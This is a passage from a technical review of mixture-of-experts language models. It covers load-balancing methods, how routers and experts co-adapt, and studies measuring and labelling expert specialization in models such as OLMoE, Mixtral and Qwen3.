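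Hou and Yurtsever attribute the better balance to the way the offset accumulates. The strength of the auxiliary loss's push depends only on the current imbalance, while an offset keeps growing for as long as its expert's load stays below average. The offset falls when the load is above average. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) analyses the rule as a one-step nudge towards underloaded experts.

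### The router and the experts record the same tokens

Load balancing controls how many tokens an expert gets. The prediction loss makes an expert suited to particular tokens, and Ahrac and colleagues show that this loss shapes the router and the expert in closely related ways.

Write $r_i$ for the router's row for expert $i$. The expert's score is $s_i = r_i\cdot x$, where $x$ is the token's hidden state. Changing $r_i$ slightly changes the score in proportion to $x$, so by the chain rule

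$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = \gamma_i\,x$$

for some single number $\gamma_i$. Now take a neuron inside expert $i$, with input weights $w$. It too begins by computing a product with the hidden state, $w\cdot x$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \delta\,x$$

for another single number $\delta$. Both gradients lie along the same vector $x$. With plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, and with $D_i$ standing for all the tokens that expert $i$ has received, the weights after training are

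$$r_i = r_i^{\text{start}} - \eta\sum_{x\in D_i}\gamma_i(x)\,x, \qquad w = w^{\text{start}} - \eta\sum_{x\in D_i}\delta(x)\,x$$

So the router's row and the expert's input weights are both weighted sums of the same hidden states. In this sense, both record which tokens the expert has received.

The derivation has limits. The numbers $\gamma_i$ and $\delta$ vary between tokens and can have opposite signs, so the two sums may not point in the same direction. AdamW, the usual training algorithm, also rescales each entry of a gradient separately. The separation between experts assumes that the softmax is applied only to the selected scores. In a model like OLMoE, which applies the softmax to all scores, a row also receives a small gradient from tokens its expert did not process.

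Ahrac and colleagues therefore checked trained models. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, among the selected experts, those with higher router scores tended to respond more strongly to the token, as the shared history predicts. Selected experts also responded more strongly than unselected ones in every layer of OLMoE, but in the other two models this depended on the layer and on which of a neuron's two input lists the researchers measured.

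They also edited the experts' input to remove its component along the router's row, without changing which experts were selected. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this hurt predictions 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical comparison direction. The direction the router uses to choose an expert evidently carries information that the expert also uses.

The auxiliary loss interferes with this record because its gradient reaches every row for every token. To measure the effect, Ahrac and colleagues trained two 1B models from the same starting weights on about 50 billion tokens each, one with the auxiliary loss and the other with bias balancing. Each model had nine expert layers with 64 routed experts, six of which ran per token. The researchers then computed the cosine similarity between the router's rows, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A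 third model used a different kind of router, described below.

| Model | Mean similarity of router rows (first, middle, last layer) | Perplexity on web text | Excess load of busiest expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss | 0.63, 0.63, 0.57 | 20.54 | 53% |
| Bias balancing | 0.32, 0.18, 0.13 | 20.40 | 8% |
| K-means router | no trained rows | 21.01 | 4% |

The rows were nearly three times as similar in the model with the auxiliary loss. That model also used a second penalty, which discourages large router scores, so the comparison is not perfectly clean. The similarity figures alone don't establish Ahrac and colleagues' conclusion that the auxiliary loss erodes specialization. If all 64 rows share a component, it adds the same amount to every score and changes neither the selection nor the softmax weights. Perplexity also differed by less than 1 percent, which suggests that the router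 could still tell the experts apart well enough.

The K-means router tests how much of a router's work is keeping this record. It has no trained weights. Each expert has a running average of the hidden states it has received, and the layer sends each new token to the six experts whose averages are most similar to it, with offsets to keep the load even. Perplexity on the training data was only 2.6 percent worse than with a trained router and bias balancing. The gap was larger on rare tokens than on common ones, and larger on tokens near the boundary between two experts than on tokens that clearly belonged to one.

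So in this model, a rule that matches new tokens to old ones, without using the quality of the experts' answers, does most of what a trained router does. That makes the router look less like a manager who judges which specialist will do best and more like a sorting rule that developed alongside the experts. The evidence comes from one configuration at 1B scale.

### Balancing within small batches

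Suppose a layer has two experts, and the router sends all code to one and all prose to the other. If half of the training text is code, the load is even and the auxiliary loss over all the text is 1, its value at perfect balance. But if the loss is computed separately for a batch that contains only code, the same routing gives $f = (1, 0)$ and $P$ close to $(1, 0)$, so the loss is close to 2, the worst possible value for two experts. A batch that contains only prose also gives a loss close to 2.

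Most training software used to do the second calculation. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that standard frameworks computed the auxiliary loss within each micro-batch, the few text sequences handled by one processor, and then averaged the results. Those sequences often came from a single source, so the penalty pushed the router to spread even one program or one legal document evenly over all the experts.

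They fix this by first adding up the counts across all the processors. In a 3.4B model trained on 400 billion tokens, extending the balancing scope from 2 sequences to 512 cut perplexity from 7.38 to 7.20. The routing also changed. With micro-batch balancing, no expert handled more than 15 percent of the code or mathematics tokens, and the experts' shares of English literature were nearly equal. With the wider scope, many experts handled more than 20 percent of the mathematics tokens. Several Chinese-language domains shared many of their busiest experts, few of which were also among the busiest for code.

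A wider scope also means more tokens per calculation, which could help by making the counts less noisy. Qiu and colleagues ruled this out by computing the load-balancing loss on a random sample drawn from all the processors, with no more tokens than a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.04, the same as with the full wide scope and better than the 8.17 of ordinary micro-batches. The improvement therefore comes from drawing tokens from varied sources.

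Widening the scope after a tenth of the training run recovered only a little over half of the benefit, apparently because routing had already begun to settle. If the experts in an older model look unspecialized, the cause may therefore be a detail of its training software more than anything about mixture-of-experts models in general.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. They write each hidden state in a batch as $h = \mu + \xi$, where $\mu$ is what the batch's tokens have in common and $\xi$ is what sets each one apart. With router matrix $W$, the scores are $W\mu + W\xi$. The $W\xi$ terms average out to about zero across the batch, so the average scores are about $W\mu$. For every expert to get an equal share of the tokens, the entries of $W\mu$ must be nearly equal, so $\mu$ adds nearly the same amount to every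 expert's score and has little influence on which experts are selected.

In a batch of code, $\mu$ includes whatever marks the text as code, and balancing within that batch pushes the router to ignore this information. If the next batch is French poetry, balancing pushes the router to ignore whatever marks French poetry. In a large mixed batch, $\mu$ includes only what all kinds of text share, so the router can still use the differences between subjects.

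The proof assumes a simplified loss and small scores, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick present the link to small batches only as a possible explanation. Their evidence from trained models fits the theory loosely. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with an auxiliary loss. In its deeper layers, hidden states grow more alike but the router's scores do not, because the router suppresses the direction the hidden states share. Trinity-Mini-Base was trained without that loss, and its router doesn't suppress a shared direction in this way. But its hidden states don't grow more alike with depth, and its developers used a different training algorithm, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of balancing.

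### Balance against specialization

Some tension between load balancing and specialization seems unavoidable. Text about chemistry is rarer than text about everyday life, so an expert that processed all of the chemistry text and nothing else would get less than an even share. For this reason, the 2026 paper *Function Over Form* calls load imbalance an inherent by-product of specialization.

Measuring the trade-off is hard because nobody knows the ideal routing for ordinary training text. Falke and colleagues built a test where they roughly knew it. They trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts, with 32 experts in one layer and four active per token, so a natural division is four experts per language. They scored each model on routing purity and utilization. Routing purity is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common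 language, averaged over the experts. An expert that received all eight languages equally would have a purity of 0.125. Utilization is the sum of the experts' loads, with each load capped at an even share, so the load of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) from the earlier example would score 0.55.

To test whether purity helps, they first forced tokens to go to their own language's experts. Forcing every token gave the worst results, because digits, punctuation and names appear in every language. Forcing only the half of the tokens most typical of one language, and letting the router place the rest, gave lower loss than any fully learned router. So even in a test designed around separate domains, the best arrangement they found only partly divided tokens by domain.

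They then compared 98 combinations of balancing method, strength and scope. When balancing covered one sequence at a time, weaker balancing raised purity and lowered utilization almost linearly. When it covered many sequences, models could score high on both. The method mattered little, since the auxiliary loss, bias balancing and two algorithms that assign tokens directly all worked well at a large enough scope. This suggests that part of the advantage once claimed for bias balancing came from comparing it with an auxiliary loss at a narrower scope. Models with both high purity and high utilization also predicted text better (a rank correlation of −0.80 with the loss).

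On an ordinary mixture of web text, the same combinations gave a correlation of only −0.28, which weakens the case that purity makes real models better. Falke and colleagues still found a benefit from wider scope in 9.6B models trained on two trillion tokens of such text. Utilization was about 0.96 in all of these models, but those with wider scope had lower loss, especially on mathematics and scientific papers. Purity isn't defined for that data, so the greater specialization of their experts is inferred rather than measured.

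Some developers also cap the number of tokens an expert can take at each step and let the excess tokens skip the experts. In the testbed, this did enough harm to reverse the main result. With a strict cap, models with strong balancing over a narrow scope performed best, and their experts were less specialized.

Hou and Yurtsever studied the same trade-off in OLMoE by measuring how much the selected expert reveals about which of seven domains a token comes from. On a scale from 0 percent (nothing) to 100 percent (the expert identifies the domain with certainty), the released model scored about 7 percent. Under bias balancing, further training on a mixed corpus left this score almost unchanged, but further training on code alone cut it to about 4 percent because the offsets spread a single domain over all the experts. Resetting the offsets to zero raised the score to nearly 6 percent and improved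 perplexity. Much of the preference for particular domains had remained in the router's weights, but the offsets had been overriding it.

### What a quota means for an expert's independence

Load balancing prevents routing collapse, which is roughly what would happen if experts competed for tokens as subagents might, with the most successful gaining influence over the model. When an expert becomes more useful to more tokens, balancing lowers its offset or increases its penalty until its share is close to even again, so it can't keep a growing share by being useful. Training also doesn't reward an expert merely for being selected. Its score rises when its output improved the prediction more than the other selected outputs did, and every selected expert gets its correction from the same gradient vector. If an expert had an aim of its own, that aim would have to come from the particular tokens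 the expert received, unless developers used a loss that gives experts separate tasks.

This argument is about how many tokens an expert processes and implies little about which ones. As Xu and colleagues note, individual inputs can concentrate on different experts while the total load stays even. The 2026 survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* similarly says that balance does not redefine experts. Bias balancing also does not change the output weights, and neither rule limits the size of an expert's output, so an expert with an average share of tokens could still have an unusually large effect on each of them.

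The quota also applies to the training mixture as a whole, not to any one conversation. Hou and Yurtsever found that in the released OLMoE, the busiest expert in each layer received on average 1.8 times an even share of tokens on mixed text similar to the model's training data. On code alone, the busiest expert received 6.2 times an even share, so it ran for more than three quarters of the tokens. A user who asks such a model for a long program could be using much the same few experts throughout.

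For rare behaviour, the quota has the opposite effect. Under an even load, each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B handles one token in 16, or 6.25 percent. Suppose that refusals of harmful requests made up 0.1 percent of the training tokens. An expert that ran for every one of those tokens would still need other text to fill more than 98 percent of its quota. Balancing therefore works against an expert devoted only to refusing, but an expert that handled refusals along with a lot of ordinary text would meet the quota.

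## Measuring which tokens go to which expert

The router's selections are easy to record, so most evidence about specialization comes from counting them. Researchers run text through a trained model, note which experts process each token, and look for experts that get more of one kind of text than another. Raw counts can mislead, because an expert that mostly processes brackets and semicolons will look like a specialist in code.

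### How to count

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose texts of the kinds to compare, such as code, law and fiction.
2. Run the model on them and record which experts the router selects for each token in each layer.
3. Work out what share of each domain's tokens an expert processes, and divide it by the expert's base rate, which is its share of all the tokens.
4. Repeat the comparison while holding vocabulary, position and context fixed.

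In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of 128 experts, an expert with an even load has a base rate of 6.25 percent. Suppose one such expert processes 12 percent of code tokens. Its ratio for code is 12 / 6.25 = 1.92, so it runs nearly twice as often on code as on text in general.

But code has a vocabulary of its own. A type is an entry in the model's vocabulary, such as "return" or a comma, and each occurrence of it is a token. Suppose 60 percent of the code tokens belong to types that also occur in prose. Counting them separately might give this:

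| Code tokens | Share of all code tokens | Share the expert processes | Ratio to base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 12% | 1.92 |
| Types that also occur in prose | 60% | 7.5% | 1.2 |
| Types that occur only in code | 40% | 18.75% | 3.0 |

For token types that appear in both code and prose, the ratio is only 1.2, so most of the apparent specialization in code came from differences in vocabulary. Even 1.2 may be too high, because the shared types still differ in frequency. An equals sign, for example, is far less common in prose than in code. A stricter comparison pairs each type in code with the same type in prose and averages over the pairs.

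Researchers report these ratios in two ways. Some start from the share of a domain's tokens that go to an expert, and others from the share of an expert's tokens that come from a domain. Measured on the same sample, the two ratios are equal. For expert $E$ and domain $D$,

$$\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(E)} = \frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(D)}$$

If code made up 20 percent of the sample, 38 percent of the tokens sent to the expert above would be code. That makes the expert sound much more specialized than saying it processes 12 percent of the code, although both figures describe the same routing.

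The base rate should be the expert's measured share of all tokens. Many studies instead use $k/N$, the share each expert would have under a perfectly even load. By that standard, an expert that processes 12 percent of the tokens in every domain would appear to specialize in all of them.

### Words and grammar

Early studies of large models found that routing depended more on words and punctuation than on subject. In *ST-MoE*, Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) examined a model with an encoder, which reads a text with gaps in it, and a decoder, which writes the missing pieces. They found encoder experts for punctuation, for articles and conjunctions, for verbs, for proper names and for numbers, but no meaningful specialization in the decoder. They suspected that the training task caused this difference, because the decoder saw only the missing pieces, in groups of 456 tokens compared with the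 encoder's 2,048, and each group covered a narrow range of text. Their explanation fits the later finding that balancing over small batches scatters a subject's tokens across experts. Current language models have only a decoder, but they train on whole texts, so the decoder result may not apply to them.

Jiang and colleagues looked for experts in Mixtral that specialize by subject. They ran the model on parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from named sources, and counted how often each expert was selected in the first layer, a middle layer and the last. Each expert's share of the tokens was very similar for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of computer-generated mathematics problems differed slightly. The router's choices did depend on the form of the text. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, especially in the first and last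 layers.

*RouterInterp* (2026) repeats this kind of count on about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile and again finds little alignment between experts and sources. It notes that an expert's real domains might not match the Pile's categories, so that each source contains some text from every domain the expert handles.

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made the strongest claim about words in *OpenMoE*, for which they trained an open model with 32 experts per layer. Its experts showed almost no preference for particular subjects or programming languages. But tokens such as "ed" and "an" went to the same few experts almost regardless of the sentence, a pattern they called context-independent specialization. One expert favoured "have", "has" and "had", while another favoured "can", "will" and "would". Expert 21 received more code and mathematics than most because the tokens it favoured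 included the equals sign and the line break.

They did find that some experts were used more for particular natural languages. Simplified and traditional Chinese shared two heavily used experts, and Japanese and Korean shared another. Since different languages mostly use different tokens, this may be a vocabulary effect too. The same doubt applies to Falke and colleagues' eight-language testbed, where each language had its own script.

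An early DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters showed the same attachment to particular tokens as OpenMoE, and Mixtral did not.

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais tested grammar more systematically in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024), running 5,000 English sentences through six models. For each part of speech in each layer, they found the $k$ busiest experts and added up their share of the tokens. The top eight experts in OLMoE handled 49 percent on average, against 12.5 percent under an even split. The top two in Mixtral handled 50 percent, against 25 percent. Punctuation was the most concentrated. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, a Microsoft model with 16 experts per layer, two experts handled 85 percent of it.

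An even split is too low a baseline here, because if the load is uneven for any reason, the busiest experts will exceed it even when grammar has no effect on routing.

Antoine and colleagues also trained a small classifier to guess a token's part of speech using only the list of experts it passed through. Accuracy ranged from 75 percent for OLMoE to 89 percent for Phi-3.5-MoE, but guessing each word's most common part of speech gets 91 percent. They also split the data by token, so the same word could appear in both the training set and the test set. A classifier that had only learned which words take which paths would also score well, so the result doesn't show whether routing depends on grammar or on word identity.

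### Position

A token's place in the text also affects its routing. If Mixtral selected experts at random, two neighbouring tokens would have the same first-choice expert 12.5 percent of the time. Jiang and colleagues measured 14 to 15 percent in the first layer, 24 to 28 percent in the middle layer and 20 to 26 percent in the last. They also counted how often neighbours shared either of their two selected experts. Chance gives

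$$1 - \frac{6}{8}\cdot\frac{5}{7} \approx 46\%$$

and the middle layer reached 62 to 67 percent.

Neighbouring tokens tend to go to the same expert, probably in part because they share most of their context. A thousand tokens from one document therefore carry much less information about routing than a thousand tokens from a thousand documents. An expert can seem to specialize in law only because many tokens from one long contract happened to go to it.

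In OpenMoE, late tokens sometimes got no expert because its developers had limited how many tokens each expert could process, and earlier tokens could reach that limit first. Few tokens were affected on web text and code, even after position 1,500. On multilingual text and chat instructions, a large share of the later tokens were affected, apparently because the router had learned to balance a different mixture of text. Xue and colleagues suspect that this is why the chat model's benchmark score fell from 4.69 on the first turn of a conversation to 3.26 on the second. Further training on instructions didn't fix the problem. Mixtral and the DeepSeek model have no such limit, but when Xue and colleagues imposed one, late tokens lost their experts in those models too.

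A researcher who counts the router's choices in a capped model will therefore credit some experts with tokens they never processed.

### The same word in different sentences

Several studies have tested whether routing depends on more than the word itself by keeping the word and changing its surroundings.

*Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas, 2024) studied small encoder-decoder models with 8 to 128 experts per layer, one of them active. It used pairs of words that people had rated for similarity to test whether more similar words also had more similar routing probabilities. In the encoder, the correlation between routing similarity and the human ratings was 0.28 for the words alone and 0.38 for the words in their sentences. In the decoder, the average correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23.

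But the decoder average hides large differences between models. Context raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.26 with 128 experts and from 0.28 to 0.38 with 64, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.15 with 32. Arnold and colleagues conclude that context matters more when there are more experts to choose from, though the trend is hard to trust because the numbers are so erratic.

Evidence from larger models is clearer. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, tested six models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They compared pairs of sentences that used a word in the same sense with pairs that used it in different senses. After correction for chance, the selected experts overlapped more when the sense was the same, most clearly in the middle layers. Their prompt asked the model to define the word, which could make its sense more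 prominent in the hidden state than in ordinary reading.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" into an everyday sentence and a programming one and ran both through gpt-oss-20b. The two occurrences shared most of their experts in the first layer and fewer in later layers. This is expected, because the hidden state takes in more of the sentence as it passes through the layers.

The largest reported difference comes from a purpose-built model with 1,024 experts per layer. According to *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), 86 percent of the experts selected for "bank" differed between a river context and a financial one. The few experts selected in both contexts mostly handled function words such as "the". With so many experts to choose from, a small change in the hidden state can change most of the experts selected, so the figure needs to be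 compared with how much the experts for "bank" differ between two sentences about rivers.

Routing in most current models therefore depends substantially on context, except perhaps in the first layers. DeepSeek's V4 models use a fixed hash to assign tokens to experts in those layers, and they seem to lose little by ignoring context there.

### Subjects

OLMoE provides the best-known evidence that some experts are selected more often for particular subjects. Muennighoff and colleagues measured the share of tokens from each source that were routed to each expert. The model selects 8 of the 64 experts in each layer for every token, so an even split would give each expert 12.5 percent. Many experts had shares far above or below 12.5 percent for scientific papers and for code, and one expert in the first layer was selected for nearly every token of the scientific papers. The shares were much closer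 to even on general web text. Mixtral's experts, measured the same way, stayed near their even split of 25 percent on every source.

Muennighoff and colleagues also measured the share of each token type's occurrences for which a given expert scored highest. In OLMoE's seventh layer, one expert was the top choice for 98 percent of the occurrences of "Jesus" and 90 percent of those of "God". Others received high shares of the tokens for days and sports events, place names in and around the Middle East, or relatives. Some experts in this layer were heavily used on both code and scientific papers. One of them received high shares of tokens such as "sq" and "GHz", so it looks like an expert for units of measurement, which are common in both sources. The expert for relatives was among the most heavily used on books.

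Each of these experts could look like a domain specialist in a raw count. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that domain and vocabulary specialization are closely linked. Their domain figures do not hold vocabulary fixed, so we don't know how much of OLMoE's preference for scientific text would remain if they did.

In later layers, the choice of expert also depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the one it had just read. Researchers who control only for the input word would miss this. For example, an expert might take "the" mainly when a legal term is likely to follow, which they could see only by sorting the tokens by what comes next.

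Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite the DeepSeek-V3 technical report as another case in which text from different domains activates markedly different experts. Olson and colleagues found a pattern in DeepSeek-R1 that cuts across subjects. A small set of experts processed most of the tokens related to "Wait" in the model's reasoning, including "probably" and "attempt", which suggest doubt about the current approach. They found these tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activations into features. Such experts might respond to uncertainty in both a proof and a medical diagnosis, in which case a count sorted by subject would show nothing unusual.

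### A standing committee

Two studies from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether experts specialize by domain. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that a small group of experts dominates every domain. Their method, CommitteeAudit, sorts MMLU questions into nine domains, averages the router's probabilities within each, and lists each domain's top experts, taking eight per layer in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B and six per layer in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

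To compare two domains, they divide the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one list. This ratio averaged about 0.87 in all three models. For lists of eight, sharing seven experts gives 7/9 = 0.78 and sharing all eight gives 1, so two domains typically had seven or eight of their top experts in common. Two random lists of eight from OLMoE's 64 experts would share one expert on average.

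They call the most consistently high-ranking experts in each layer a standing committee. Each committee has one to five members, and one in DeepSeek-V2-Lite held 70.5 percent of its layer's routing weight. In a case study, words such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the" repeatedly went to committee members across several domains, while technical terms were spread over many other experts.

The headline numbers have a major limitation because, by default, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the router's output only at the last token of each question. At that point the model is about to write an answer choice, so its situation is much the same whether the question is about law or chemistry. The counts could therefore show nearly identical experts for both questions even if the model used different ones for the earlier tokens.

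A comparison with counts over all tokens supports this suspicion. At the last token of MMLU questions, a single expert in OLMoE's first layer received 21.5 percent of the routing weight, nearly 14 times an even share. In Hou and Yurtsever's count of mixed text, the busiest experts averaged 1.8 times an even share. The first figure is a sum of weights and the second is a count of selections, but that difference alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

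To check whether the multiple-choice format was responsible, Wang, Xu and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages. They again found committees of one to four experts per layer. They list committees for both the multiple-choice questions and the web texts in 14 layers. The two committees share exactly one expert in eight of those layers and none in the other six. This overlap is more than chance would produce, but it is far from a single committee serving all text.

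They also suppressed the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. In the three layers they highlight, MMLU accuracy fell from 39 percent to between 3 and 12 percent, and the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. These experts clearly matter for answering, but the test doesn't show that the committee matters more than any other heavily used group, because they didn't suppress other experts for comparison.

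### Experts for mathematics

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, answer their question with a yes. They first identify the tokens in a domain's questions that most affect the model's predictions, which they call domain-specific tokens. Then they score each expert $e$ for a domain $D$:

$$g(e) = P(e\mid D)\,\big[P(\text{specific}\mid e) - P(\text{common}\mid e)\big]$$

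An expert scores highly if it runs often on the domain and most of the tokens it processes there are domain-specific. For example, if an expert processes 20 percent of the tokens in mathematics questions, and 60 percent of the tokens it processes are domain-specific, it scores 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.04.

They took the top-scoring expert for mathematics in each of ten models and tripled its routing weight. Accuracy on a sample of mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose in all ten, by 3 to 45 percent. This steering experiment tests whether using an expert more changes the answers, which routing counts can't show.

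The score doesn't show that these experts are domain-specific, because it uses only one domain and has no base rate. An expert that processed important words in every subject would score 0.04 in mathematics, law and biology, and could rank first in all three. The experiment on the ten models also doesn't compare the chosen expert with a randomly chosen one.

Some other results from Do and colleagues strengthen the objection. In gpt-oss-120b, boosting chemistry experts raised accuracy on chemistry questions from 50 to 79 percent. But an existing method that boosts experts associated with reasoning in any subject reached 78 percent, and ordinary fine-tuning reached 80. Three very different changes gave almost the same gain, so the original score was probably low for a reason unrelated to chemistry.

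In gpt-oss-20b, they boosted different numbers of biology experts. Accuracy was 76.4 percent with no boosting, 73.6 with five boosted experts, 73.3 with ten, and 78.7 with twenty. When they instead multiplied the weights of those twenty by 0.1, which should have made the experts less influential, accuracy was 77.0, still slightly above the original. Differences of a point or two may be noise, but these results give little evidence that a particular group of experts holds the model's knowledge of biology.

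So the study gives good evidence that the trained router's weights are often not the best ones for a benchmark, but weak evidence that the experts it boosts are specialists. Its conclusion is also more compatible with CommitteeAudit's than it sounds, because a model could use the same few experts heavily in every subject and still benefit from giving a particular expert more weight.

### Why the studies disagree

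The number of experts limits how specialized any expert can look. At most, an expert processes every token of a domain, so under an even load its ratio can't exceed $N/k$. That maximum is 4 in Mixtral, 8 in OLMoE and 16 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Mixtral also has only eight experts per layer, so each has to cover many unrelated kinds of text, and its overall mix of subjects could be close to average as a result.

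Mixtral's initial experts may also have been near copies of one another. Muennighoff and colleagues and Xue and colleagues both suspect that its developers made them by copying the feed-forward blocks of an existing model, Mistral 7B. Such experts are less likely to diverge than experts that begin with separate random weights. If this is right, one of the most cited results against specialization comes from an unusual model.

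Length of training is a less convincing explanation. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute OpenMoE's context-independent routing to insufficient training, and OpenMoE trained on only 1.1 trillion tokens, compared with about 5 trillion for OLMoE. But routing settles early. After 20 billion tokens, up to 60 percent of OLMoE's selections matched those of the finished model, compared with 12.5 percent expected by chance, and 40 percent of the way through training, about 80 percent did. OpenMoE's routing hardly changed when its developers cut the proportion of code in the training data from 52 to 20 percent. Longer training would therefore have had to change selections that were already fairly stable, though the hidden states they are based on may have kept improving.

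Narrow balancing spreads domains across experts, but changing how the router selects experts can concentrate each domain in fewer of them. *ReMoE* (2024) compares small models with eight experts per layer. With ordinary top-k routing, most experts received a roughly even share of every source. The alternative router runs every expert whose score is above zero, so the number of active experts varies from token to token. In a middle layer of the model with this router, one expert received more than half of the tokens from scientific papers, code and a programming question site.

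Even within a single model, the answer depends on which layers a study measures. It will mostly find sensitivity to words in the first layers and more sensitivity to context in the middle layers. Xue and colleagues presented results from one layer because they saw no significant difference between layers in OpenMoE, but the layers of gpt-oss-20b do differ significantly.

The text may be the most underrated cause. Many studies use benchmark questions of fewer than 200 tokens and stop measuring before the model starts to answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave gpt-oss-20b a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The two unrelated texts activated nearly identical experts in the deeper layers. Once the model began working on the exam question, its choice of experts diverged from its choice for the passage. The researchers suspect that gpt-oss begins its answers in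 a standard way, so the deeper layers are preparing much the same opening by the end of any prompt. ERNIE 4.5, a Baidu model that doesn't write out its reasoning first, showed no comparable effect.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also tested long texts. They took solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems by 60 reasoning models and measured which experts the solutions activated in three mixture-of-experts models. When two reasoning models solved the same problem, their solutions had about 60 percent of their most-used experts in common. One model's solutions to two different problems overlapped about as much. The way a solution is written apparently affects routing as much as the problem it solves, so if a study takes legal texts from textbooks and medical texts from chat logs, a difference in style could look like a difference in subject.

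### What a routing count leaves out

A router is a linear map, so tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick therefore argue that specialization comes from how the model arranges its hidden states, not from the router itself. If code and law go to different experts, their hidden states must differ, but they would also differ in a model with no experts. Similar routing is even less informative, because tokens with quite different hidden states sometimes get similar scores.

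These studies sorted text by source, word, grammar, position or sense, not by what a speaker or the model was trying to achieve. Their results are compatible with experts that process certain tokens or perform narrow operations. They show no sign of experts with goals, but the studies were hardly designed to find any. A better test would compare how often each expert is selected during refusals and during harmless answers about the same subjects, with vocabulary matched between the two.

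Counting the tokens an expert receives also doesn't show what the expert does with them. OLMoE's expert for "sq" and "GHz" might mark the preceding number as a measurement, make a particular next word more likely, or return a vector so small that it changes almost nothing. An expert can also be specialized in its output without being selective about its input. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts that may receive tokens from any subject but consistently raise the probability of the same words. This specialization in output increases sharply in OLMoE's late layers. Counting tokens by subject would make such experts look like generalists, and it would also miss a domain spread over a few neurons in each of many experts.

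## Describing what one expert does

An expert can receive a token and do almost nothing with it, so *The Expert Strikes Back* measures how much experts change the hidden state and uses a language model to describe the passages where the change is largest. The paper labels more than a thousand experts in three models this way.

### From large outputs to a one-sentence label

The Hamburg researchers measure expert $i$'s effect on a token $x$ by the length of the vector that it adds to the residual stream:

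$$g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert_2$$

An expert with a router weight of 0.5 and an output of length 1 moves the hidden state by 0.5. One with a weight of 0.2 and an output of length 6 moves it by 1.2, more than twice as far, even though the router gave it a lower weight.

They took one random 32-token snippet from each of about 62,500 documents in the Pile, for a total of 2 million tokens. A snippet's score for an expert is the score of its highest-scoring token. They kept each expert's top 40 snippets, gave 20 of them to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, and asked it to describe the expert's role in 3 to 12 words.

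Gemini also received the tokens that the expert's output made more likely, as estimated by a shortcut called the logit lens. A language model predicts the next token by multiplying its final hidden state by a matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens multiplies the expert's output directly by the same matrix. If an expert runs on "New" and its output raises the scores of "York", "Zealand" and "Jersey", it probably completes names. The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, where the hidden state is still far from being a prediction.

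To test a label, they gave it to Gemini again with 20 new snippets and asked which ones fitted. Ten were among the expert's own top 40, and ten came from other experts in the same layer. The result is an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of accepted snippets that really were the expert's) with recall $R$ (the share of the expert's snippets that Gemini accepted):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

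In one failure, Gemini described an expert in OLMoE's last layer as predicting verbs of "achievement and overcoming", apparently because a few of the expert's snippets contained striking words such as "defeat" and "prevail". Most had ordinary verbs like "pull" and "call". The scorer accepted only one of the ten genuine snippets and none of the others, so precision was 1, recall was 0.1 and the F1 score was 0.18.

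Such failures were rare. The researchers labelled the experts in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and most labels scored above 0.8. Qwen3's labels often scored above 0.9, which the researchers attribute to its sparser routing. Three models are too few to establish that. The researchers also describe ERNIE as one of the denser models, but it selects a smaller share of its routed experts than OLMoE does (6 of 64, against 8 of 64).

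### How much a label covers

An F1 score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds, because a scorer that accepted all 20 snippets would get 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Each expert also has only ten genuine snippets, so missing one lowers recall by 0.1.

The choice of snippets matters more, because a label can score well and still miss most of what the expert does. Gemini wrote the label from the few snippets where the expert's effect was strongest, and the genuine snippets in the test came from the same set of 40. If tokens were spread evenly across experts, an OLMoE expert would process about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens.

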